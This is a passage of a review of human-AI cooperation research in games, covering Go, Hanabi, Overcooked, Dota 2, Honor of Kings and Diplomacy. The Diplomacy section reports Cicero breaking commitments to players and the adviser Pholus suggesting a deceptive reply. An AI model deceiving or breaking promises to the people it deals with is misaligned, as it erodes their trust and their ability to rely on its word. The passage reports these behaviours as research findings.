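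シュエ (2026), in *人間プレイヤーの着手を誘導する囲碁AIに向けて*, extended this method to steer the opponent's play. The program predicts the opponent's possible replies, multiplies the probability of each by the number of points it would lose, and adds the results. Suppose the opponent has a 50% chance of making a six-point mistake after one move, and a 10% chance of making a ten-point mistake after another. The expected losses are 3 points and 1 point, so a program meant to help the opponent should favour the second move, and one meant to challenge them should favour the first.

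A single setting controlled the direction and strength of the steering.

| Setting | Effect intended | Opponent's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Easier positions | 1.805 points |
| 0.8 | Slightly easier | 2.014 points |
| 1.0 | No steering | 2.310 points |
| 1.2 | Slightly harder | 2.907 points |
| 1.4 | Harder positions | 3.160 points |

At the extreme settings, steering either reduced the opponent's average loss by 22% or increased it by 37%. As in the chess experiments, the program was better at causing mistakes than preventing them, though the two settings may not steer equally strongly. Helping a partner is also harder than helping an opponent, because another player moves before the partner does.

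The opponent in this test was the Go program Pachi, not a person. HumanSL, a network that the KataGo project released in 2024 to imitate people of a chosen rank, predicted Pachi's replies. Its predictions were good enough to steer Pachi, although a chess model of human play was useless for partnering a weakened Stockfish. Pachi may play more like a person than the weakened Stockfish did. Steering also has an easier goal, since it only has to change the size of the opponent's mistakes, while the chess program had to win more games than Leela would have.

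Hsueh and Ikeda's tests of HumanSL show how difficult it is to build a realistic stand-in for a person. The network predicted 40.0% of moves by weak amateurs (16 kyu) and 56.3% by the strongest amateurs (9 dan). People tend to reply close to the opponent's last move, and adjusting the network for this habit raised its accuracy to 46.8% and 57.8%. When HumanSL always played its most probable move, it won 82.5% to 97.5% of its games against programs of the rank it was meant to imitate. When it chose moves at random according to their probabilities, it won only 24.5% to 38.5%.

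Hsueh and Ikeda explain this by comparing the most probable move to a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. Random selection keeps those mistakes and occasionally picks a terrible move that most people would avoid. The Maia hand in the hand-and-brain tests also chose at random, so it may have been weaker than a typical person rated 1100. If so, adapting to the weak partner could have looked more valuable than it would be with people.

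### Tests with people

There seems to be no published experiment in which people play with one of Hamade's programs or a similar strong partner. In the closest experiment, by Narayanan and colleagues, a program replaced only some of each person's moves, with corrections suited to that person's likely later play. This helped weak and mid-level players, which is encouraging, but the program did not share the whole game with them.

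Club players in the hand-and-brain experiment by Nargund and colleagues did not find Maia a comfortable partner, even though it plays in a human style. On scales from 0 to 6, their average ratings were 3 for how well its moves fitted their plans and 2.72 for satisfaction. One said the program "wasn't kind of understanding me", and another described the brain role as "double thinking", because they had to choose a piece and also guess what Maia would do with it. A skill-compatible program would take over some of that guessing when it was the brain, but a person in that role would still have to guess the program's moves.

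A direct test would pair the same people with Leela in some games and an adapted program in others, without telling them which, against teams of equal strength. The number of games needed depends on how much of the simulated benefit carries over to human partners. Without draws, a score of 66.5% would exceed 50% by twice the standard error after about 40 games. A score of 53.3%, the median with models of individual players, would take more than 900.

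## Cooperating without agreed signals: Hanabi and Overcooked

In Hanabi, the value of an action depends largely on how the partner interprets it, whereas a chess player can judge a partner's move from the board alone. Programs that learn by self-play develop conventions, or shared understandings of what actions mean, that no human partner knows.

### One hint, two readings

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds one pile per colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card it places, up to 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card recovers one token. Three wrong plays end the game, and researchers usually score such a game as zero.

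*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes Hanabi programs that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" when the partner's newest card was playable. Suppose a person playing with such a program holds a red 4 and, as the newest card, a blue 1. The red pile stands at 1 and the blue pile is empty. The program hints red, meaning "play your newest card". The person assumes the hint is about the red card and plays it, hoping it is the red 2 that the team needs. The team loses one of its three lives. A copy of the program would have played the blue 1 and scored.

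Self-play produces such a convention by accident. Early in training, the program hints and plays almost at random. If a few red hints happen to be followed by a successful play of the newest card, training makes the program slightly more likely to give that hint and to respond by playing that card. Both partners are copies of the same network, so the signal and its interpretation change together until the convention is fixed. Another training run may settle on green, or on the oldest card, and score just as well. If a strategy contains ten independent two-way choices like these, two separately trained programs will agree on all ten about one time in a thousand.

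Programs therefore play far better with copies of themselves than with each other. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which averages 24.65 points in two-player Hanabi and gets a perfect score in 77.5% of games. But when *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learned programs from separate training runs, the pairs scored barely more than zero.

A cautious partner would sometimes avoid conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a toy version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching conventions earn 10 points, mismatched ones earn nothing, and the safe option earns 6. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either convention, picking one earns 5 on average, so the safe option is better. A program trained only with copies of itself always earns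 the 10, so its training doesn't teach it to choose the safe option with a stranger.

Self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones because an opponent's mistakes help the program. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a program that assumes perfect play from its opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative version, it expects 8 points and gets 1, because its plan only works if its partner plays perfectly.

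### Training with a model of a person

Carroll and colleagues tested a remedy in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. They waste time if they block each other or both do the same job.

The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They trained one network to imitate the players using half of this data, and a second network using the other half. The new program began with self-play and then gradually switched to playing with the first network, which did not learn from the games. The second network simulated a human player in the tests. Hamade and colleagues later used Maia as a partner model in chess in much the same way.

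The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and paired each person with one program for all five kitchens. The program trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens it did better with people than people did with each other.

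In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top one. When its human partner started filling the other, it stood waiting for the partner to deliver the soup from the top pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs played as if everyone would walk in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Most participants in Overcooked experiments are not experts. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through the website Prolific and gave them a tutorial round before they played. Such experiments show how programs cooperate with beginners, who may be more willing than experts to follow a program's lead.

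### Training with many different partners

Collecting human games is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that a program could do well without them. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 programs separately by self-play, and save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
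2. Freeze these partners and train a new program to score as well as possible with all of them. Since they cannot adapt to the new program, it has to adapt to them.

Including unskilled partners in training made a large difference. When paired with an imitation model of human play, the agent trained with the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries, while one trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7. When paired with a partner that moved at random, they averaged 8.6 and 1.0, respectively.

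In a test with 114 people from Prolific, each person played 20 one-minute games with different programs and regularly compared their last two partners. The program trained with Fictitious Co-Play made more deliveries with people than those trained by self-play or against a human model, and people preferred it to both. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

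This does not show that human data is unnecessary. The researchers recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the training partner, so the human model was probably poor. A better one might have reversed the result.

Varied training partners also fail to prepare a program for people with other goals if the partners all learned to pursue the same one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play program had trained with no partners who preferred tomatoes, and it added onions to the person's tomatoes, making a soup that wasn't on order.

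Later researchers tried to vary the conventions themselves. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four programs with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, which trains on deliberately different conventions, beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner. The evidence for that lead was modest (p = 0.045) and came from a single kitchen.

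### Staying close to human habits

A program can also learn what works while avoiding moves that people would rarely make. The human-regularised policy chooses move a with probability

P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here h(a) is the probability that a person would choose move a, Q(a) is the program's estimate of the result, and λ sets how much weight human habits get. ∝ means "proportional to", so the program divides each value by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

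Suppose one move has Q = 0.6 but people choose it only 10% of the time, while another has Q = 0.5 and people choose it 90% of the time. At λ = 0.1, their weights are 0.1 × e⁶, or about 40, and 0.9 × e⁵, or about 134, so the first move has a probability of 40/174, or about 23%. At λ = 0.02, the difference in Q favours the first move by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to about 94%. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.046. A very large λ reproduces human play, and a λ close to zero almost always selects the move with the higher Q.

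Human habits are useful here because Q depends on a prediction of what the partner will do next. The program's estimate is least reliable for moves people rarely make, because it has little data on how people respond to them. Giving up 0.1 of estimated value for a familiar move may therefore be worthwhile. Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero uses a similar policy.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the formula throughout their Hanabi program in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They trained a network to imitate the players in about 240,000 online games, then generated new games with several values of λ to create simulated partners ranging from average to very strong. They trained a program to play well with these partners, with a small penalty for moves that people would rarely make. During actual games, the program also searched ahead to avoid serious blunders.

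They tested it with 56 people of mixed skill. Each person played one game with an expert human, one with the new program and one with a simpler program, which had trained with an imitation model as its partner but had not been steered towards human moves. They set usernames and response times to hide which partners were programs.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the simpler program | With the human-regularised program |
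|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, were excellent partners for other experts but poor ones for beginners. Skill alone cannot explain this difference. Experts learn a few well-known sets of conventions from online communities, which beginners do not know. The averages for the two programs are too close to tell them apart.

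Hu and colleagues then had experts alternate between the two programs for up to 20 games. The human-regularised program averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, and 32% of its games were perfect. The simpler one averaged 21.21 over 111 games, with 23% perfect. The researchers call these differences in score and perfect games suggestive (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058, respectively), but those values match one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11, so the advantage could easily be chance. Both programs did better than they had with experts in single games, perhaps because the players had time to learn how the programs played.

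### What people thought of learned partners

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) built on an experiment that MIT researchers ran in 2021, in which 29 people played three games of Hanabi with each of two programs, without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The other program had learned by Other-Play, a form of self-play that swaps the colours between partners during training. A rule such as "red means your newest card" stops working because the partner may see a different colour.

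The scores did not differ significantly, though with only 29 participants a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. People preferred SmartBot by a large margin. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Experienced players rated the learned program especially badly. One scored 70 points in three games with it and only 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. Other-Play can leave private conventions in place as long as they treat all colours alike. Some versions used any colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, which few people would guess.

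The 2025 experiment had 241 participants and eight programs. Each person played four games with one program and four with another, and the first game with each did not count. This time some learned programs were among the best liked. They were trained with off-belief learning, which produces a series of programs. The level 1 program takes every hint at face value, the level 2 program assumes that its partner plays like level 1, and so on. Conventions therefore develop from the literal meaning of hints rather than by accident.

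The team's score still only weakly predicted how people rated their partner. The correlation was 0.20, excluding a program that moved at random, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Some measures of the program's behaviour, such as the variety of its actions, predicted ratings somewhat better. But the comparison covered only seven programs, and the measures might have ranked differently with another selection.

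Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the program played a card, the program should have known that the card was unplayable. Obvious mistakes appear to damage trust more than their effect on the score would suggest, though people may also object to good moves that look like mistakes.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, directly measured how much players rely on conventions. They calculated how often a play should succeed given only the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints. The "convention gap" is how much more often players actually succeed. If certain cards should be playable 60% of the time and players succeed with them 90% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points. Both people and off-belief programs used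 conventions most in the middle of the game, but people also used them earlier and later than the programs did. People did no better than the level 2 program on the conventions that both used.

People can also learn a program's conventions by being told them. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi programs that learned to follow a strategy given in ordinary language. People coordinated much better with a program when they knew the instruction it had been given.

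### The coordination challenge and language models

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four human-like Hanabi bots, two for two-player games and two for three-player games, to give researchers a common test. They trained the bots on nearly 148,000 games from the website hanab.live, in which players followed the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies. Networks trained only by imitation were brittle and lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games. Further training through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human moves, reduced this to 0.1% or less. Entrants receive 3,079 human games for training and play 1,000 games with the bots, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them.

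In the first two-player results, off-belief learning had the highest average score, 21.04, although it used no human games. A program trained against an imitation model scored 19.41, Fictitious Co-Play 14.01 and ordinary self-play 10.16. Fictitious Co-Play had trained with 144 partners, so the variety that worked in Overcooked was not enough for Hanabi. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions included the H-group conventions. With or without them, it lost all its lives in at least half of its games.

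Language models have since become much better partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to each write a Hanabi-playing program that would cooperate with unknown partners. Each model had two hours to write its program and test it by self-play. The program then played without further help from the model. The table gives average two-player scores.

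| Program | With a copy of itself | With a separately developed version | With the human-like bots | With a bot following H-group rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
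| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Adding randomness to training made separate versions of the self-play program compatible with each other but did not help them play with the human-like bots, so conventions that work between such programs can still fail with other partners.

The last row combines two methods. GPT-6 Astra was given the H-group conventions and wrote a program that followed them. A neural network then trained by self-play, with a penalty for disagreeing with that program. This resembles the human-regularised policy, except that the network is kept close to written conventions instead of recorded games. The network scored best with both outside partners.

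In a newer version of Overcooked, code written by the strongest language models also beat earlier methods in every kitchen when paired with separately written code. The models' training data may have included material about the game, which would make it easier for the programs to coordinate. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, so it probably had not memorised solutions for them.

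### Simulated partners and real ones

Nearly all of the newest results come from tests with simulated partners, and such tests have often predicted which methods would work with people. Carroll et al. and Strouse et al. both found that the program that did best with an imitation model also did best with real players. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a program trained with varied, imperfect partners worked well with both imitation models and 40 people.

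The size of an improvement is harder to predict. Carroll and colleagues found a smaller benefit with people than in simulation, and suggest that people learned to work around the self-play programs' habits, which their simulated human could not do. The Hanabi bots take earlier moves into account, so an unexpected action can change how they play, but they learn nothing from one game to the next.

People also divide the work differently when their partner is a program. In experiments for *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over successive games of Overcooked, while people paired with a program kept scoring about the same. The people playing with a program tended to deliver the dishes themselves and leave the onions to it. A model trained on games between two people might never show this behaviour.

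A simulated partner also represents only the players it learned from. The games that Hu and colleagues collected had an average score of 15.88, while the two-player games released for the coordination challenge averaged 23.37. Selection may explain part of this difference, since none of the released games scored below 13. Even so, a program that suits one group may not suit the other. Off-belief learning scored 19.70 with bots that imitate H-group players but only 5.19 with a bot that follows H-group rules strictly, so a program's score can depend heavily on which bot is used to represent a community.

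Simulations are therefore good for ruling out bad partners but unreliable for choosing between good ones. They also cannot reveal whether people will trust a program or want to play with it again. Researchers still study these questions with people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used Hanabi games played by 94 participants to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

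Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that only games with people can fully validate their bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with humans. Experienced Hanabi players would be especially useful testers for the new programs because, in the mixed-skill experiment by Hu and colleagues, they were the only group that scored higher with a human expert than with either program.

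## Sharing plans during play: team video games and Diplomacy

Partners in team video games have little time to communicate, whereas Hanabi's rules restrict what partners may tell each other. A program playing Dota 2 acts several times a second, so a person cannot approve each action, and the partners can at most agree on a plan, such as attacking together at a certain place. Diplomacy players have minutes to talk before each turn, but their allies are also their rivals and may break promises.

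### Mixed teams without a common plan

In Dota 2, each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a building in the opposing base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. The program ran five copies of one network, one for each hero. Every copy received nearly the same information about the game and chose an action 7.5 times a second. OpenAI made mixed teams by giving some of the heroes to people.

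OpenAI showed this at the event where its program beat the champions. Well-known people from the Dota 2 scene played with three bots on their team, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. The public could then try it for a few days, and 18,689 people did. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) gives a total of 35,466 cooperative games. These numbers show how popular the format was, but to measure the teamwork, OpenAI would have had to compare the mixed teams' results with those of five bots against the same opponents.

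OpenAI was surprised that the program could play with people at all, because it had trained only with copies of itself. Self-play may have done less harm here than in Hanabi because many actions in Dota 2, such as joining a fight, help a teammate who doesn't know why the program chose them. Testers said they felt supported and had learned from the bots. Sheever, a Dota 2 commentator, said that a bot had sacrificed itself for her hero as if it were sure she knew what she was doing, "and then obviously I didn't". She was joking, but a program whose teammates have always been as strong as itself could easily overestimate a human teammate.

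DeepMind trained its capture-the-flag agents with more varied partners. In the game, two teams of two try to steal each other's flag within five minutes, on a map none of them has seen before. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents at once and drew each agent's teammates and opponents from the group (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each agent controlled its own character and could not send messages to the others.

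In a tournament with 40 people, the organisers mixed humans and agents at random. DeepMind (2019) reports that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and their chance of winning was then 5%. Two equally good pairs would each win half of the games that were not drawn, so replacing one agent with a person made a pair much weaker.

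Talking and practice helped people more than an agent teammate did. Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, won 25% of their games against a fixed pair of agents after twelve hours of practice. The agents had faster reactions and better aim than people. They hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people. Some of the agents' reputation for collaboration may have come from being good at the game.

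### Commands in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings, a mobile game from the Chinese company Tencent, resembles Dota 2. Players can drag a signal onto a small map to tell teammates where to go and what to do. Tencent's program Wukong easily beat strong human players but could not use these signals. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a version that could send and receive them.

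A command has a location, an event and a time limit. "Come and kill the dragon", for example, names the place, the attack and the moment when the plan ends. The researchers divided the map into 144 squares and set the limit at 20 seconds, because strong players completed 80% of their plans in that time. The program handles commands in three steps:

1. For each of its heroes, a network trained on strong players' games proposes a command. The program adds any command a human teammate has sent.
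2. A second network, the selector, estimates the value of each command for that hero and picks the highest.
3. The hero goes to the chosen location and does whatever the program rates best there. If the command came from a person, the program keeps the location but replaces the event with its own choice.

The selector learned these values through self-play. The reward for carrying out one command is

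reward on the way + 2 × reward after arriving

where the rewards include gold, kills and damage to enemy towers. The selector also takes later commands into account, with less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hero would earn 1 point on the way to the dragon and 4 after arriving, or 3 and 2 by clearing weak enemies nearby. The dragon is worth 9 and the other plan 7, so the hero goes to the dragon. A hero too far away to arrive in time would earn only the 1 point and should ignore the command.

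To teach heroes to carry out commands, the researchers rewarded them for moving closer to the location given in the command. When the reward was large enough, the heroes completed almost every command but won far fewer games, because some commands were bad and could get a hero killed. The researchers settled on a reward at which the heroes completed 82% of commands and the win rate hardly changed.

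The program also sends commands to people. Every 20 seconds, it picks a human teammate, estimates which of its heroes' plans would be most valuable for that person to join, and displays that plan as an ordinary signal, which the person can ignore.

Gao and colleagues tested the program with 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. The researchers slowed the program's reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to match those of strong players. The opponents were always five programs that ignored commands, and participants did not know which kind of program was on their own team. The table gives the teams' win rates.

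| How the program treated commands | One person (top 30%) | One person (top 1%) | Two people (top 1%) | Three people (top 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Followed one at random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Used the selector | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

The selector won most often in all four columns, and obeying commands at random did worse than ignoring them. If each person's 20 games in the one-person format were split evenly between the programs, each win rate comes from about 100 games. The selector's lead over the program that ignored commands is then about 2.2 standard errors for the weaker group and 1.7 for the stronger one. The selector also led with two and three people, which makes the result more convincing.

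A win rate of 54% does not establish synergy. A team of five programs that ignored commands would win 50% of its games against copies of itself, and the four-point difference is less than one standard error. In games without people, a team of five programs with the selector won 57.8% of its games against Wukong, which is about as strong as the opponents in the human tests. Those programs could send each other commands, which the researchers did not allow in the human tests. The commands clearly made people less of a handicap, but a team without people might still have been slightly better.

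The program followed 73% of commands from the top 1% of players and 61% from the weaker group. People followed its commands more often, 79% of the time in the top group and 73% in the weaker one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the stronger and weaker players rated the program with the selector 4.5 and 4.3 overall, compared with 2.5 and 2.7 for the program that ignored their commands. They rated the random program only 1.2 and 1.3, although they thought it responded to their commands slightly better than the one that ignored them. They probably cared more about losing than about whether the program responded.

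### Rewarding the partner's own goals

Players want things besides winning. In a second Tencent experiment, the 30 participants voted on their goals, and a high personal score for their contribution got more votes than victory. They also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlight moments and collect more resources. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Wukong to help its partner achieve these four goals while still trying to win.

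The simplest approach is to reward the program whenever its partner does well, but it then gets credit for things the partner did alone. In simulation, a program trained this way followed its partner around for the whole game and won much less often. The researchers therefore first had ordinary Wukong play with a model of a strong human player, to estimate how well the partner would do without special help. The new program's contribution is

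gain = partner's result − partner's expected result with ordinary Wukong

If a partner who would normally score 8 points from some position scores 10, the gain is 2, and the training encourages the actions that led to it. If the partner scores 9 when 9 was expected, the program gets no credit, even though the partner did well. The training combined these gains with the usual reward for winning. Half of the training games used teams of only programs, so that the new program would keep its ability to win.

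Each participant then played 20 games with four teammates of either kind, again without knowing which.

| | Top 30%, ordinary Wukong | Top 30%, new program | Top 1%, ordinary Wukong | Top 1%, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| Personal score | 7.44 | 9.10 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Participation rate | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
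| Resources | 4.98 | 5.80 | 5.30 | 6.28 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 2.40 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Overall preference (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.95 | 3.06 | 4.19 |

With the new program, the weaker group did better on all four personal goals than the top 1% did with ordinary Wukong. Both groups won slightly less often with it than with ordinary Wukong. Each win rate appears to come from about 150 games, so either drop could be chance, but the win rate also fell slightly in simulation, where each program played 10,000 games.

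The ratings probably overstate the benefit a little, because the researchers had told participants that their teammates would help with their individual goals, so ordinary Wukong was bound to disappoint. One player commented that it left them "feeling isolated and undervalued". Even so, the preference is large and fits the Hanabi experiments, where the team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked their partner.

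The researchers also tried a version that helps with personal goals only when its estimated chance of winning is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the program wins more games but helps the partner less. In these experiments, the researchers decided for all players how to weigh winning against personal goals, so a player who cared only about winning could not tell the program to stop helping with highlights.

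### Cicero's plans and promises

Each Diplomacy player controls a European power and competes for supply centres, the territories that count as points. One player's unit can support another's attack, so allies need to know each other's plans before they write their secret orders. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that even when the rules forbid talking, players use their moves to show others their plans.

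Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, plans its moves with a policy that stays close to human play, like the human-regularised Hanabi program. A language model then writes messages to fit the planned moves. If Cicero is playing France and plans to send a fleet to Portugal, its messages should be consistent with that. But Cicero can change its plans after sending a message, so it may still break its promises. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

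In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this success came from negotiation. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero playing the remaining powers. The players knew that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. Comparing results for the same power is more informative. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, and Cicero with 7.9. For France the averages were 6.7 and 7.7, and for Italy they were almost equal.

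The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. These three used ordinary language in some games and could only exchange information about moves in others. In the rest, the system sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained players only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 more. This is strong evidence that Cicero doesn't need to talk to copies of itself, but weaker evidence about people, who might end an alliance with someone who sends them nonsense.

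To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before negotiating. They counted someone as persuaded if their final orders included a move that another player had suggested and that was not in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Message quality may not explain the whole difference, since players could usually tell by the end of the game which opponents were Cicero and may have discounted its suggestions.

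People trusted Cicero less than its behaviour seems to justify. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But Cicero broke a commitment to a person in only 0.76% of its messages, while people broke one to each other in 1.5%. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half of those the software detected were real. People also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other.

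### Diplomacy players with an adviser

Some of the same researchers then turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) reports 12 games with 41 players, some experienced and some who had never played before. On every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to receive suggested orders, suggested messages to other players, both or neither. Pholus updated its advice to a player whenever that player sent a message.

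| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Players often reworded a suggested message or used only some of the suggested moves, so low acceptance does not mean that they ignored the advice. The researchers estimated that players gained the most supply centres per turn with both kinds of advice, and slightly more with move advice than with none. Message advice alone appeared to do slight harm. This estimate may understate the value of message advice, since an alliance formed on one turn can bring gains several turns later.

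In one game, the player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. Pholus suggested a deceptive reply to Russia's questions about the attack. The player instead asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw and kept the city. Pholus also sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted as an ally. The researchers suspect that it was still recommending the best moves for Cicero rather than moves that fit the player's plan.

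Gu and colleagues conclude that novices with advice played as well as experienced players and occasionally better. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, although three or four of the seven usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with.

This is encouraging, but five games are very few. The statistical model has one term for experience and another for advice, so it appears to treat advice as worth the same to everyone and cannot show whether novices benefited more. Catching up with the experienced players was not enough to win most games, because Cicero was also playing and won eight of the 12. A novice who copied every suggested move and message would have played much as Cicero does. Novices could therefore have secured a high minimum level of play, as a chess player with an engine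 can, but they followed the suggestions only about a third of the time.

Pholus gave the advice it calculated, even when that advice did not suit the player. Chess experiments have also included advisers that deliberately mislead.

### Recent trials with spoken plans and advice

Newer systems let people describe a plan in their own words. *F.A.C.U.L* (Liu, 2025) describes a companion for the shooting game Arena Breakout: Infinite. A player can say "clear the second floor" or "take cover behind that tree", and the program identifies the place or object, acts and replies by voice. Such instructions are more precise than the signals in Honor of Kings, from which the program kept only the location.

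Spoken commands seem to help experts least. *Adaptive Command* (2025) tested a system that turns plain-language instructions into actions in the strategy game StarCraft II. The system made managing an army and economy less mentally demanding for players at every level, but experts rated it lower than novices and intermediate players did. Experts may already do much of that work automatically and want finer control than a short instruction allows.

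Advice during fast play also has to be spoken, because players have no time to read. *LeagueBot* (2026) studied a voice companion that gives information and encouragement to novices in League of Legends, a game like Dota 2. The companion doesn't control a character, so the player has to carry out every suggestion in time.

Two other trials differed in how much the partners could tell each other. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) had 24 people solve a stone-pushing puzzle in virtual reality with an AI companion. In one mode the companion waited for spoken orders, in another it proposed a strategy and waited for the player to confirm it, and in a third it pushed all the stones itself. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) prohibited talking, so teams of two or three had to work out the program's intentions from its actions. The game advanced only once everyone had chosen an action, so the program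 could not benefit from speed, as the capture-the-flag agents could.

### What people could command, refuse and see

The systems differ most in whether a person can stop a plan before the program acts on it.

| System | What the person can command | What the person can refuse | What the person sees of the program's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five and the capture-the-flag agents | Only their own character | Nothing the program does | Its actions |
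| Honor of Kings, 2023 | A location, which the program may ignore | The program's commands to them | Signals on the map |
| Honor of Kings, 2024 | Only their own character | The program's help, only by playing differently | Its actions |
| Cicero as another player | Their own orders, plus any proposal they like | Any proposal from Cicero | Messages, which may become outdated |
| Pholus | All their own orders and messages | Any suggestion | Suggested orders and messages |
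| Virtual-reality companion that discusses its plan | Whether the plan goes ahead | The whole plan | The strategy, before it starts |

Waiting for approval is easy in a puzzle and takes up little of a ten-minute turn in Diplomacy. In Honor of Kings, a plan lasts about 20 seconds, so a person who took five seconds to check each one would use up a quarter of the time available to carry it out.

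## What human experts learn from strong programs

Someone who plays better with a program's help may not have learned anything from it, and may play no better than before without it. Learning could mean playing better later without the program, or understanding why its moves are good. A player can improve without that understanding. For example, a Go player who memorises a program's reply to a common opening will benefit whenever opponents play the expected moves, but may not know how to respond when they play something else.

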